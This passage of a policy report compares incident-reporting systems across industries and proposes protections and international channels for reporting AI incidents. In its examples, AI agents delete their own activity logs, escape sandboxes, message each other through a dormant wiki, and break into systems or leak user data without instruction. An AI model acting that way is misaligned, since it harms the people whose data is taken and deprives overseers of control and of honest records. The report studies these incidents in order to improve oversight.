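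Voluntary reporting is sometimes nearly complete. A study described by Wei and Heim estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA, mostly through one central system but also through at least ten others. Bird strikes often leave evidence and nobody is blamed for them, which probably explains why they are reported so much more completely than drug reactions are in medicine.

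American railways copied the ASRS with much less success. NASA runs their version too, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. NASA's neutrality was evidently not enough by itself, and Wei and Heim attribute the difference partly to industry support, which the FAA had sought by involving airlines and staff early.

#### Both kinds of report in one EU law

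Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. It requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report events set out in a separate list. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. Anyone may also report events not on the list, and each organisation and country must run a channel for such reports.

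In European aviation, compulsory and voluntary reports use the same required fields and a taxonomy compatible with ICAO's, and the national databases feed a central European one. An analyst can therefore search for every event in which ice blocked a sensor, whether or not the law required the report. The organisation rates the risk of each event, and the authority reviews the rating using a common European method. A similar review would help with a problem in the OECD's AI form, where reporters choose the severity level themselves.

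The regulation also bars employers from punishing staff for what they report, and governments from prosecuting an unintentional breach that they know of only from the report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

Denmark had tried a similar combination earlier, in a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents but kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for reporting. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation safety network, the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. That increase is too large to be explained by more dangerous flying, so most of it must have come from events that controllers had previously not reported. Because the duty and the protection began together, we can't tell from the figures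 which mattered more, though the experience with Swedish doctors suggests that a duty alone would have done less.

#### How much reporting contributed to safer flying

Flying has become much safer since the ASRS began. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a fall in risk by a factor of about 39.

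Reporting can explain only part of the fall in accident rates, and no reliable figure exists for its share. Over the same period, airlines installed alarms that warn of approaching ground or other aircraft, engines became more reliable, and crews began to train in realistic simulators and learned to challenge a captain's mistakes. Accident rates were already falling before 1975, and no comparable group of airlines got the new equipment without the reporting.

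The case for reporting rests on the particular hazards it can reveal. Wei and Heim cite research showing that the ASRS found safety information unavailable from other sources. A warning like the one United gave its own pilots in 1974 might well have prevented the TWA crash. This suggests judging an AI reporting system, at least in its early years, by the faults it leads companies to fix, because a fall in serious incidents could have many causes.

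### From climate recommendations to climate law

The Financial Stability Board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015. In June 2017 the task force recommended 11 voluntary disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company would explain, for example, which directors oversee climate risk and how its business would fare if the world warmed by 2°C.

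Many companies followed the voluntary recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), but selectively. For its 2023 status report, the task force used software to review the reports of more than 1,300 listed companies. The share that made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures rose from 18 percent for 2020 to 58 percent for 2022, yet only 4 percent made all of them. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to classify climate statements and applied it to the reports of more than 800 companies that publicly supported the TCFD. They found that the companies mostly disclosed the less important information, and concluded that only a legal duty would change this.

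From January 2021, Britain required its largest listed companies to state whether their reports were consistent with the TCFD or explain why not, and wider legal duties followed in 2022. When the financial regulator checked the first reports, more than 80 percent of companies claimed consistency, though some of them had published very little on the relevant subjects. The rise from 18 to 58 percent in the status report overlaps with these first duties, so it cannot be attributed to voluntary pressure alone.

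An older British rule offers better evidence on whether disclosure changes behaviour. Since 2013, listed British companies have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared them with similar European companies that did not have to, and found that the British companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others without a significant loss of profit margin. The rule covered only emissions, so the result may not extend to the rest of the TCFD's list, such as statements about governance or strategy.

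In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board turned the TCFD's recommendations into IFRS S2, an accounting-style standard that countries can adopt. The TCFD disbanded a few months later.

| Subject | TCFD (2017) | IFRS S2 (2023) | National law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four headings, 11 disclosures | Same headings, with much more detail | Mostly the same headings |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | If appropriate | Required if material, with a year's delay | Some countries delay it further; a US federal rule left it out |
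| Figures specific to an industry | Guidance for some sectors | Companies must give them | Varies |
| Purpose | Inform investors | Inform investors | EU rules also cover the company's own effect on the climate |
| Who reports | Volunteers | Each country decides | Different size limits and start dates |

The TCFD's headings stayed almost unchanged, so a company that had reported under them could keep the outline of its old report, but it lost most of its freedom to skip the difficult parts. The remaining differences are mainly about who must report, how soon and for whose benefit. These are political choices that a technical standard could not settle. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a weaker rule in March 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later, while California wrote its own law.

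The intermediate British step might suit AI well. A state could require developers to declare whether they follow the federal Key Practices on control incidents and to explain any departure. SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large developers to describe how they use national and international standards. The British experience suggests that someone should also check the declarations.

### Nine industries compared

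Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries. For each reporting system, they asked what it is for, who reports to whom, which events it covers, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's name and what happens after a report. They classified systems in detail from only seven of the industries, because reporting in hospitals and workplaces is too decentralised to classify in the same way. The table gives one feature of each industry and its likely bearing on AI.

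| Industry | Feature of its reporting | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Compulsory reports to a regulator, and three international exchanges for different kinds of facility | National duties can coexist with exchanges for learning |
| Aviation | The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different staff | Engineers, testers and users may need separate channels |
| Pesticides | Doctors, poison centres, farm workers and several agencies hold parts of the record | Harm from AI may be just as scattered |
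| Pharmaceuticals | One system with different forms for patients, doctors and companies | One database does not require one form |
| Cybersecurity | Dozens of overlapping federal requirements | Fragmented rules hinder learning |
| Dams | A shared directory with records from government, engineers and private collections | AI incident databases lack this support from industry |
| Rail | A copy of the ASRS that few companies joined | A good design can still fail |
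| Workplace safety | Much of the reporting happens inside individual firms | Nobody sees the overall pattern |
| Health care | In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm | A threshold based on injury would miss most events |

Wei and Heim find that regulators usually run compulsory systems, which cover severe harm and can lead to penalties, while agencies without power to punish usually run voluntary systems, which are meant for learning. They suggest that governments with both aims may need separate systems. The federal Key Practices come close to this division because companies report voluntarily to offices at NIST and the NSA, neither of which regulates AI developers. Reports made to California's emergency office under SB 53 could also be used as evidence for a fine.

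Unclear rules make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Carmakers with vague duties to hand over documents about defects denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the fault it had disputed. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. In the states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. SB 53 requires developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. This could also let thefts go unreported, since a developer may never learn what the thief did with the weights.

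A single contact point can work even when many agencies need the reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes calls about chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each report to the responsible agency. This is simpler than the EU's proposed cyber portal because the caller does not have to work out which laws apply. Bommasani and colleagues add that the agencies receiving AI reports may already have enough power to act on them, and that the reports can show where they do not.

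Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits, and they warn that lessons from the United States may not apply in other countries.

### Where the comparisons break down

Drug safety monitoring depends on combining reports of similar cases. A drug is chemically the same in every country, and companies code reactions with a shared medical dictionary, so a regulator can notice, for example, that 40 patients in nine countries had liver failure after taking it. AI has no agreed dictionary of failures. A developer may also update a model every few weeks, and its customers connect it to different tools. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent may combine tools and data in ways that did not exist during testing, which makes it hard to tell whether two failures are the same.

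Airlines benefit from one another's safety because a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI developers compete partly on the capabilities that an honest report might describe, and they have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but they hardly exist in AI companies. Wei and Heim also worry that copying the close cooperation between the FAA and airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator. The ASRS collects reports from people about mistakes that they or their colleagues made, while an AI agent's mistake may go unnoticed until somebody reads the logs.

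Climate reports come out once a year, and a company can prepare them for months, so they offer little guidance for a developer that has only days to report an incident. They are a closer match for compute reports and summaries of risk. Companies had an agreed way of calculating emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, long before most governments made them publish the results, and IFRS S2 relies on it. No method for calculating training compute is as widely accepted yet, though the European Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum's principles already agree on much of it.

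## Protection for those who report, and channels for near misses

A useful incident report records what went wrong, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards failed. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts to show what the company knew and when. The federal Key Practices add to this legal risk, because a company that follows them also keeps tamper-resistant logs and writes a root-cause analysis and an after-action report, all of which a court could order it to hand over.

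Mandatory and voluntary reporting can therefore work against each other. Suppose an agent deletes parts of its own activity log during a coding test. Nobody is hurt, and the developer's lawyers conclude that the event does not fall under California's deception category. An engineer wants to send the case to NIST as a control incident. If she does, California's attorney general might obtain her account, disagree with the lawyers and seek a fine for failing to report to the state. The state duty makes her report much riskier, which gives the company a reason to send nothing. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting.

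Legislators can reduce the problem by keeping voluntary reports away from the officials who enforce mandatory reporting, or by limiting what those officials may do with them.

In October 2026, federal officials did the opposite, as the Super Intelligence Force's warning against late reports showed. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that lawyers and legislators were debating which law to use. One option was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It punishes intentional access to other people's computers, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the company's staff knew or intended, and a candid report may supply it.

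### Five forms of protection

The table compares the protection in three AI laws.

| Protection | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | Yes | Probably, since it largely follows SB 53 | No blanket exemption, but authorities must protect confidential information |
| Limit on use in enforcement | No | No sign of one | No, except for some supervised tests |
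| Anonymity | Internal channel for staff at large developers | No special provision | Anonymous channel to the AI Office |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on serious risks | None of its own; general labour law applies | Yes, through a separate EU directive |
| Neutral recipient | No | No | No |

Anyone can ask an American agency for its documents, so a competitor could request a report on how an AI agent escaped. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and employees' reports from California's public-records law, but Cal OES can still pass them to other agencies. The EU's authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under the AI Act.

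CIRCIA, the cyber reporting law whose final rule is still pending, is the fullest American model for limiting how reports can be used against the companies that file them. The statute generally bars agencies from regulating or penalising a company on the basis of information they obtained only from its report to CISA. Plaintiffs cannot obtain the report, or drafts that the company wrote solely to prepare it, and courts cannot admit them as evidence. The underlying facts are not protected, so a plaintiff can still demand the server logs and question the engineers.

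None of the three AI laws goes this far. The AI Act lets national authorities take into account whether a company reported its own violation when they set a fine. It also rules out fines under the Act for companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing new AI, though they still have to pay for any damage they cause. (This kind of sandbox has nothing to do with the sealed computing environments that agents have escaped from.)

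Anonymity is more useful to employees than to AI companies. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides the pilot among thousands of others, but very few companies train frontier models. Anyone who read an account of about 700 agents attacking a model-sharing platform would know which company's agents they were. For employees, SB 53 requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous tips about suspected violations since November 2025.

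SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An engineer who reveals that AI agents used a dormant wiki to pass messages might not qualify, because nobody has shown that the episode posed such a danger. The EU whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors and former staff, but it covers violations of EU law, so it may not protect someone who reports a near miss that violates nothing.

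NASA can promise pilots confidentiality partly because it does not regulate them. None of the three AI laws sends reports to a similarly neutral body. In California, Cal OES collects the reports, but nothing stops it from sharing them with the attorney general, who enforces the law. In New York, according to Matias and Zhang, one new office will both monitor incidents and enforce the law. The EU's AI Office also does both for the most powerful models.

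Bodies suited to running a voluntary channel may already exist. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every institution that evaluates AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. That is an advantage here, since a company has less to fear from an office that cannot fine it, though they treat it as a weakness in oversight. Funding may be the larger obstacle. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the yearly budget of the main federal centre for testing AI at 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for its British counterpart.

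### The November 2026 recommendation

The Super Intelligence Force changed its approach at its meeting on 12 November, when it asked agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, an unnamed official told Bloomberg. According to Shorouk News, the officials thought that agencies' standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg presented the limit on liability as an incentive for AI companies to report serious security incidents.

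Other accounts suggest that the relief is mainly for the victims of AI attacks. CNA reported that an administration spokesperson described options to help critical infrastructure providers come forward without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes the task force's reasoning that "the cybersecurity risk environment has changed" for organisations whose protections were reasonable only a short time ago. On this reading, a bank overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack would benefit, but the developer of the attacking agent might not. Relief for victims does nothing to make developers more candid about their own models.

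The Force cannot make agencies comply, because its role is to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An agency that agrees can decline to bring cases, but it cannot cancel a duty that Congress wrote into a statute. It can also change its mind, and federal law generally gives agencies five years to seek civil penalties. If a company reported an incident in January 2027 and the relief ended in November, an agency could still sue over that incident in 2031, unless it had promised in writing not to.

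For criminal cases, the Justice Department's own task force is to write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell. The department could use that guidance to give companies credit for early reports, but the Force's recommendation does not require it to.

Private lawsuits also remain possible. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) reports that legal experts expect a plaintiff could sue the company that made a rogue agent, the company that deployed it or the company it breached, and that one incident could lead to several claims. States can also act, as California's attorney general did when he sued OpenAI in November. The European AI Office can continue its investigation of OpenAI whatever the US federal government decides.

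The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their systems for threats and share what they find, but it will expire in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. It covers information about cyber threats, so it would help a developer whose agent exploited an unknown software flaw much more than one whose agent submitted a visa application.

### Designs for a joint system

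CSET proposes a federated system in which one federal body would set minimum requirements and agencies would adapt them to their own sectors. Companies would have to report certain incidents, anyone could volunteer others under clear guidelines, and an easily accessible channel would take reports from the public and journalists. The law would require the triage tool's maker to report the woman's injury. A nurse who had overruled a bad ranking the week before could volunteer that near miss, and the patient's family could file its own account. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents to find the root cause.

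CSET left the detailed contents of the reports to later research. Its design also needs a rule on who can read which reports. If the regulator that fines hospitals can search nurses' reports, hospitals may discourage nurses from filing them.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires reports of near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and her co-authors that Schwab and colleagues cite. In a September 2026 brief focused on frontier developers, GovAI proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses, as well as covering testing and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases, more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, with checks that they carried them out and shared the lessons with the industry. Finally, GovAI recommends pilot safe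 harbours to encourage candid and early reports.

Under these recommendations, a developer that has to report near misses, keep all the evidence and admit outside investigators will be more exposed than before, so the safe harbour has to offer something substantial in return. A regulator could start with a pilot that waives fines only for near misses, provided the developer files within ten days and fixes the fault. After a year, it could compare the reports with those from before the pilot. The pilot would be worth extending if developers were disclosing faults that the regulator had not known about, and disclosing them sooner, but an increase in filings alone would show little.

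In January 2025 an Indian government subcommittee on AI governance recommended a national database of AI incidents that would not begin as an enforcement tool or aim to penalise those who reported. The IT ministry's guidelines of November 2025 kept the database proposal. Since 2022, India has also required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to CERT-In, the national cyber response team, within six hours. Failure to do so is an offence.

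This division is reasonably clear for companies. An Indian bank whose loan model wrongly rejects applicants could describe the error to the database without fear of a penalty for reporting it. If attackers tampered with the model, the bank would have to report to CERT-In within six hours, even if it had already told the database. But the subcommittee's promise is a policy recommendation, and a court or another ministry could still use the bank's submission to the database until a statute prevents it.

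Matias and Zhang, of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, object that a system built around frontier developers will miss much of the harm. Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot see how people use the model, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates rather than by training compute. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of those downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

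Protection has to work differently for reporters such as a small firm that connects a free model to its accounting software. Such a firm has no compliance department, may never have heard of control incidents, and is more likely to need a simple form than immunity from fines. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. They also want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, because the person who describes an incident may be responsible for it.

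### Objections to protection

Critics of safe harbours fear that a developer could ignore warnings for months, file a vague report after an accident and escape the fine. A safe harbour can exclude recklessness, concealment and repeated failures, as aviation's protections exclude crimes and accidents. It can also lapse if the developer withholds evidence or does not fix the fault. Someone has to check that developers meet these conditions. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has said the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested outside auditors who would report to company boards, with officials able to verify their findings.

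A regulator could still give up a strong case in exchange for facts it would have learned anyway. Limiting the first safe harbours to near misses avoids most of this risk, since a near miss has no victim and usually leads to no fine.

Near misses could also flood the authorities with trivial reports. A developer may run thousands of tests a month, and agents probably run into their limits in many of them. The developer could send a monthly table of minor events and full reports only on the serious ones. The table should include the number of tests. If a developer records 38 near misses in 2,000 tests in March and 60 in 6,000 tests in April, the total rises, but the rate falls from 19 to 10 per thousand tests.

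*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on the press, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. Because the state also records how many miles the cars drive, analysts can calculate a collision rate. The press-based records arrived an average of 170 days late and left out many minor events. Public reports therefore cannot replace compulsory ones, though they can reveal types of harm that no law covers yet.

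The most serious objection to confidential reporting is that it can hide harm from victims. If a developer tells a regulator that its agent copied a clinic's files, and the regulator keeps the report confidential, the patients may never find out. A confidentiality rule should therefore protect the report but preserve the duty to inform the people affected. They would learn what happened to their data, while the method the agent used would stay with the technical staff. Under a rule like CIRCIA's, victims would still lose something, because they could not use the company's frankest account in court and would have to prove the same facts from logs and testimony. That loss is easier to justify for near misses than for injuries.

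### Protection in the United States and a duty in Germany

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has its European headquarters in Munich. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, an engineer discovers that an AI agent working on customer support has uploaded 30,000 conversations to a public file-sharing site without being told to. All the users live in Germany, and many had asked about their health. The developer takes the file down within an hour but cannot tell who has downloaded it.

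In the United States this is a control incident, and the developer can voluntarily report it to NIST. Because nobody is injured, the developer does not have to report it under California's or New York's AI laws. Suppose the FTC has followed the Force's recommendation and promised not to penalise companies that report such incidents within ten days and before any authority finds out.

EU data protection law requires the developer to notify the Bavarian data protection authority by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. Because the conversations include health questions, the developer probably also has to tell the users without undue delay. The incident then becomes public, whatever confidentiality NIST has offered.

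German law gives the developer some protection. The authority cannot use the notice in proceedings to fine the developer without the developer's consent, but it can use evidence it finds independently. Users can still claim damages. Their lawyers could ask a federal court in California to order the developer to produce its copy of the NIST report, because American law allows courts to collect evidence for foreign lawsuits. The FTC's promise would not prevent this, since it binds only the FTC. A rule like CIRCIA's, which covers the document itself, would give the developer a much better argument against producing the report.

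The order of the reports matters too. If the developer notifies Bavaria on Thursday and NIST the following Monday, an authority will have found out before the federal report arrives, and the developer may lose the American protection by meeting the German deadline. It can avoid this by filing both reports on the same morning. A better-drafted safe harbour would count a report to a foreign authority as part of the developer's own disclosure.

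## Exchanging reports between countries

In the Munich example, the developer had to notify the Bavarian authority and could choose whether to tell NIST. Neither office had a duty to inform the other, and sharing a form, a deadline and a definition would not create one. Compatible rules let a company write one report for several governments, but a government that the company leaves out still does not receive it.

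In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting public data on medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the notice went to a low-level public email inbox. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, before the government had any formal notice of the breach.

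California's law would not have helped. The breach injured nobody, so OpenAI had no duty to report it to Cal OES, and Cal OES can forward reports only to American authorities.

### When to tell another government

Governments don't need to hear about every AI incident abroad. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) set out the original version of a procedure for deciding which incidents to escalate internationally, which they tested on ten incidents. They based it on the AI Act, the EU code of practice and SB 53, and on incident rules from fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance.

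The procedure has three outcomes. An incident *escalates*, meaning that governments should coordinate a response, if it harms people in several countries, if stopping it requires action abroad, or if permanent damage in one country affects others. Governments use an *alert* to share information or offer help, for example when a country lacks the experts to investigate or the power to compel a foreign developer to act. Otherwise, governments take no international action.

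| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how certain is that? | Drop the case only if AI involvement is unlikely |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | None by default, so the case continues |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did a model give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction? Did someone steal a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Any yes: escalate |
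| 4. Pattern | Did a related incident with the same root cause occur recently? | Assess the incidents together |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | Yes: escalate |
| 7. Permanence | Does permanent damage have consequences in other countries? | Yes: escalate |
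| 8. Near miss | Did a severe incident almost happen, through a fault that other systems may share? | Yes: alert |

Several triggers come from other fields. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox, however mild, and criterion 3 applies the same logic to AI. Criterion 4 resembles the EU's rule for banks, which must count related computer failures together if they occur within six months. Gomez and colleagues chose shorter periods: 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 if they share a way of using AI, and 90 if models from different companies develop the same fault. The last period is the longest because such patterns take time to emerge.

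For harm, they use a severity scale from MIT whose upper levels lie between the AI Act's undefined "serious" and California's very high thresholds. Each country can choose its own cut-off without changing the order of the questions. Two countries following the same procedure could therefore still disagree about whether to escalate, but they could see exactly where they disagreed.

### One incident in three countries

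An American developer runs research agents on servers rented from a cloud company in Dublin. On Monday 1 March 2027, a pathology laboratory in Brisbane discovers that an intruder has copied 12,000 patient records and deleted 400 test results. The intruder is one of the developer's agents, which used a leaked password while compiling statistics on blood tests.

1. **Cause.** On Monday, the laboratory knows only that the intruder came from a server in Dublin. Confidence that AI was involved is low, so the case stays open. On Tuesday, the cloud company identifies its customer, and the developer finds the break-in in its logs.
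2. **Scope.** No exclusion applies.
3. **Immediate triggers.** The developer stops its agents and confirms that none is still running. If it could not confirm this, the case would escalate at once.
4. **Pattern.** The developer finds no similar break-in by the same model in the past 30 days. It cannot check whether other companies' agents have done the same thing, because only a body with reports from several developers could know that.
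5. **Harm.** Nobody is injured, and the assessor rates the loss of privacy at level 3.
6. **Spread.** The agent had opened its own account with the cloud company and put the records on a public web page, where strangers are downloading them. The developer has no access to that account. Only the company in Dublin can remove the page, so the case escalates.

If the cloud company had removed the page before the assessment, the assessor would move on to permanent damage. Gomez and colleagues express the overall loss as:

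I = (C × N × D) + C_r

C is the cost per person or organisation affected, N is their number, and D is the irreversible share of the damage, from 0 to 1. C_r is the cost of getting operations running again. If each lost test result costs $150, backups restore 300 of the 400 results, and repairs cost $20,000, the loss is 150 × 400 × 0.25 + 20,000 = $35,000. On Monday nobody knows whether the backups work, so D has to be 1 and the loss is $80,000. The formula is only an illustration, but the assessor uses the worst plausible value of D to decide whether to escalate. The lost results matter only in Australia, so criterion 7 is not met.

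The case could still have produced an alert if the agent had tried to change the laboratory's blood-type records and a safeguard had stopped it. This is because patients could have died without the safeguard, and other developers' agents might find leaked passwords too.

The procedure does not specify who should make these decisions or whom they should tell, which Gomez and colleagues leave for later work. In the Brisbane case, Australia can see the harm, the cloud company has the account records and the developer has the agent's logs, so no single authority could complete all the steps on Tuesday without asking someone abroad.

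Their own tests also show how much depends on the scoring. They give two explanations for escalating the case of Grok's sexual images. In one passage the combined harm passes the severity threshold, while in another it stays at level 3 and the case escalates because it crossed borders. They also discard a case of military targeting as outside the scope, although criterion 2 as written has no exclusions. Finally, a chatbot available worldwide may constantly cause some psychological harm, which would always meet criterion 6, so they suggest escalating only when such harm rises abnormally.

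### Channels in Europe and among allies

The EU has the most developed system for exchanging reports. National authorities pass reports under Article 73 of the AI Act to the Commission through the procedure EU countries already use to warn one another about dangerous products. Article 75 also lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the relevant information. A French authority could use this to find out whether the fault in the Lyon triage tool came from the underlying model.

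The system mostly operates within the EU. In the Brisbane case, a developer that had signed the code of practice would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. Under Article 78, the Commission can share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Australian regulators might therefore have to wait for lawyers to settle an arrangement before they could see the AI Office's report about Australian patients.

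The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is open to every government, but it relies on press reports. Gomez and colleagues add that the main incident databases depend on English-language media, which makes harm elsewhere less visible. The monitor would probably list the Brisbane case only after newspapers had covered it, too late to help remove the web page. Governments also cannot use it to send each other confidential notices.

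The international network of AI safety institutes might be a better starting point. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Australia, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, but not China. Its members have run joint tests of models, so their staff know one another and can understand technical reports. An Australian official with a contact at the American institute might have learned about the Medicare breach sooner. But the network exists for testing and research, and its members have no duty to report incidents to one another.

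International AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris did not create such a duty either. Gomez and colleagues note that the resulting commitments are voluntary and lack response protocols and thresholds for action. The EU's cyber and financial rules have both, but they cover an AI incident only when it is also a cyber or financial incident.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel and a "super intelligence dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

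In a November speech, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a plan for a channel through which the United States and China could promptly warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the governments were still establishing the channel, but he gave no result from a formal round.

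After the US and Chinese leaders met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements released after the talks mention the agreement. An unwritten promise may still restrain both sides, but it is a poor model for a channel for reporting incidents, because officials need to know which events to report and to whom.

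The channel could be most useful for preventing mistaken accusations. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would probably suspect American intelligence. American officials could call within hours to explain that the agent was acting without instructions. This would work only if the American government already knew about the escape and Chinese officials believed the explanation.

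Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, doubt that either government has the information it would need to send. The United States still has no federal reporting duty, and the White House Accord sets no requirement or deadline for telling regulators.

China's government, by contrast, has broad power over technology companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently called for controls on model behaviour and safeguards against loss of control. But oversight is divided among several ministries and agencies. According to the Slovenian version of the same commentary, in Delo, many of the top technical experts work at private research institutes. These institutes cannot demand access to a company's best models, let alone inspect its internal logs.

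Lee and Hedlin recommend that the United States adopt binding rules on testing and outside audits, with an industry association or government agency choosing and paying the auditors. For China, they suggest that the Cyberspace Administration could set reporting rules while technical bodies develop the tests. The American rules will probably take longer, because they depend on Congress or on a White House that has so far preferred voluntary agreements.

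### Secrets, distrust and translation

An incident report can describe an unpatched software flaw, a company's test methods or classified information. The more it helps the recipient understand an incident, the more it could help a rival build a weapon or copy a product.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, shows that a first notice can be short. A country must give the time, place and nature of an accident, the facility involved and the likely cause, and it can provide information in confidence. Reports of accidents with nuclear weapons are optional. An AI notice could similarly give the time, the kind of system, the countries affected, whether the system is still running, and a person to call. The developer could withhold the method of escape. For the laboratory in Brisbane, such a notice would be enough to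 get the web page removed.

The comparison is weaker on trust, because AI incidents may be easier to hide than nuclear accidents. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. If an AI agent attacks a country's computers, that country may see only a rented server in a third country, and the developer's government could stay silent and hope that nobody would trace the attack. Requiring notice as soon as the developer's government knows would help, but other governments would have trouble finding out whether it had complied.

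Some incidents would also be awkward to report through any channel. In 2025, hackers used an Anthropic coding tool for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Gomez and colleagues' procedure would escalate the case, but Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so an American official who reported it to Beijing would be telling the suspected sponsor what investigators had found. The channel therefore suits accidents better than attacks. This is another reason to separate uninstructed actions from instructed ones, as the US Key Practices do.

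Translation adds smaller difficulties that could matter when time is short. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). A translator who took the American term literally might think that a notice concerned only systems more intelligent than people. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, although many Western rules treat accidents and break-ins differently. Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" resembles the AI Act's legal term but lacks its definition. A bilingual list of examples would probably resolve more of these difficulties than a negotiated definition.

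### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

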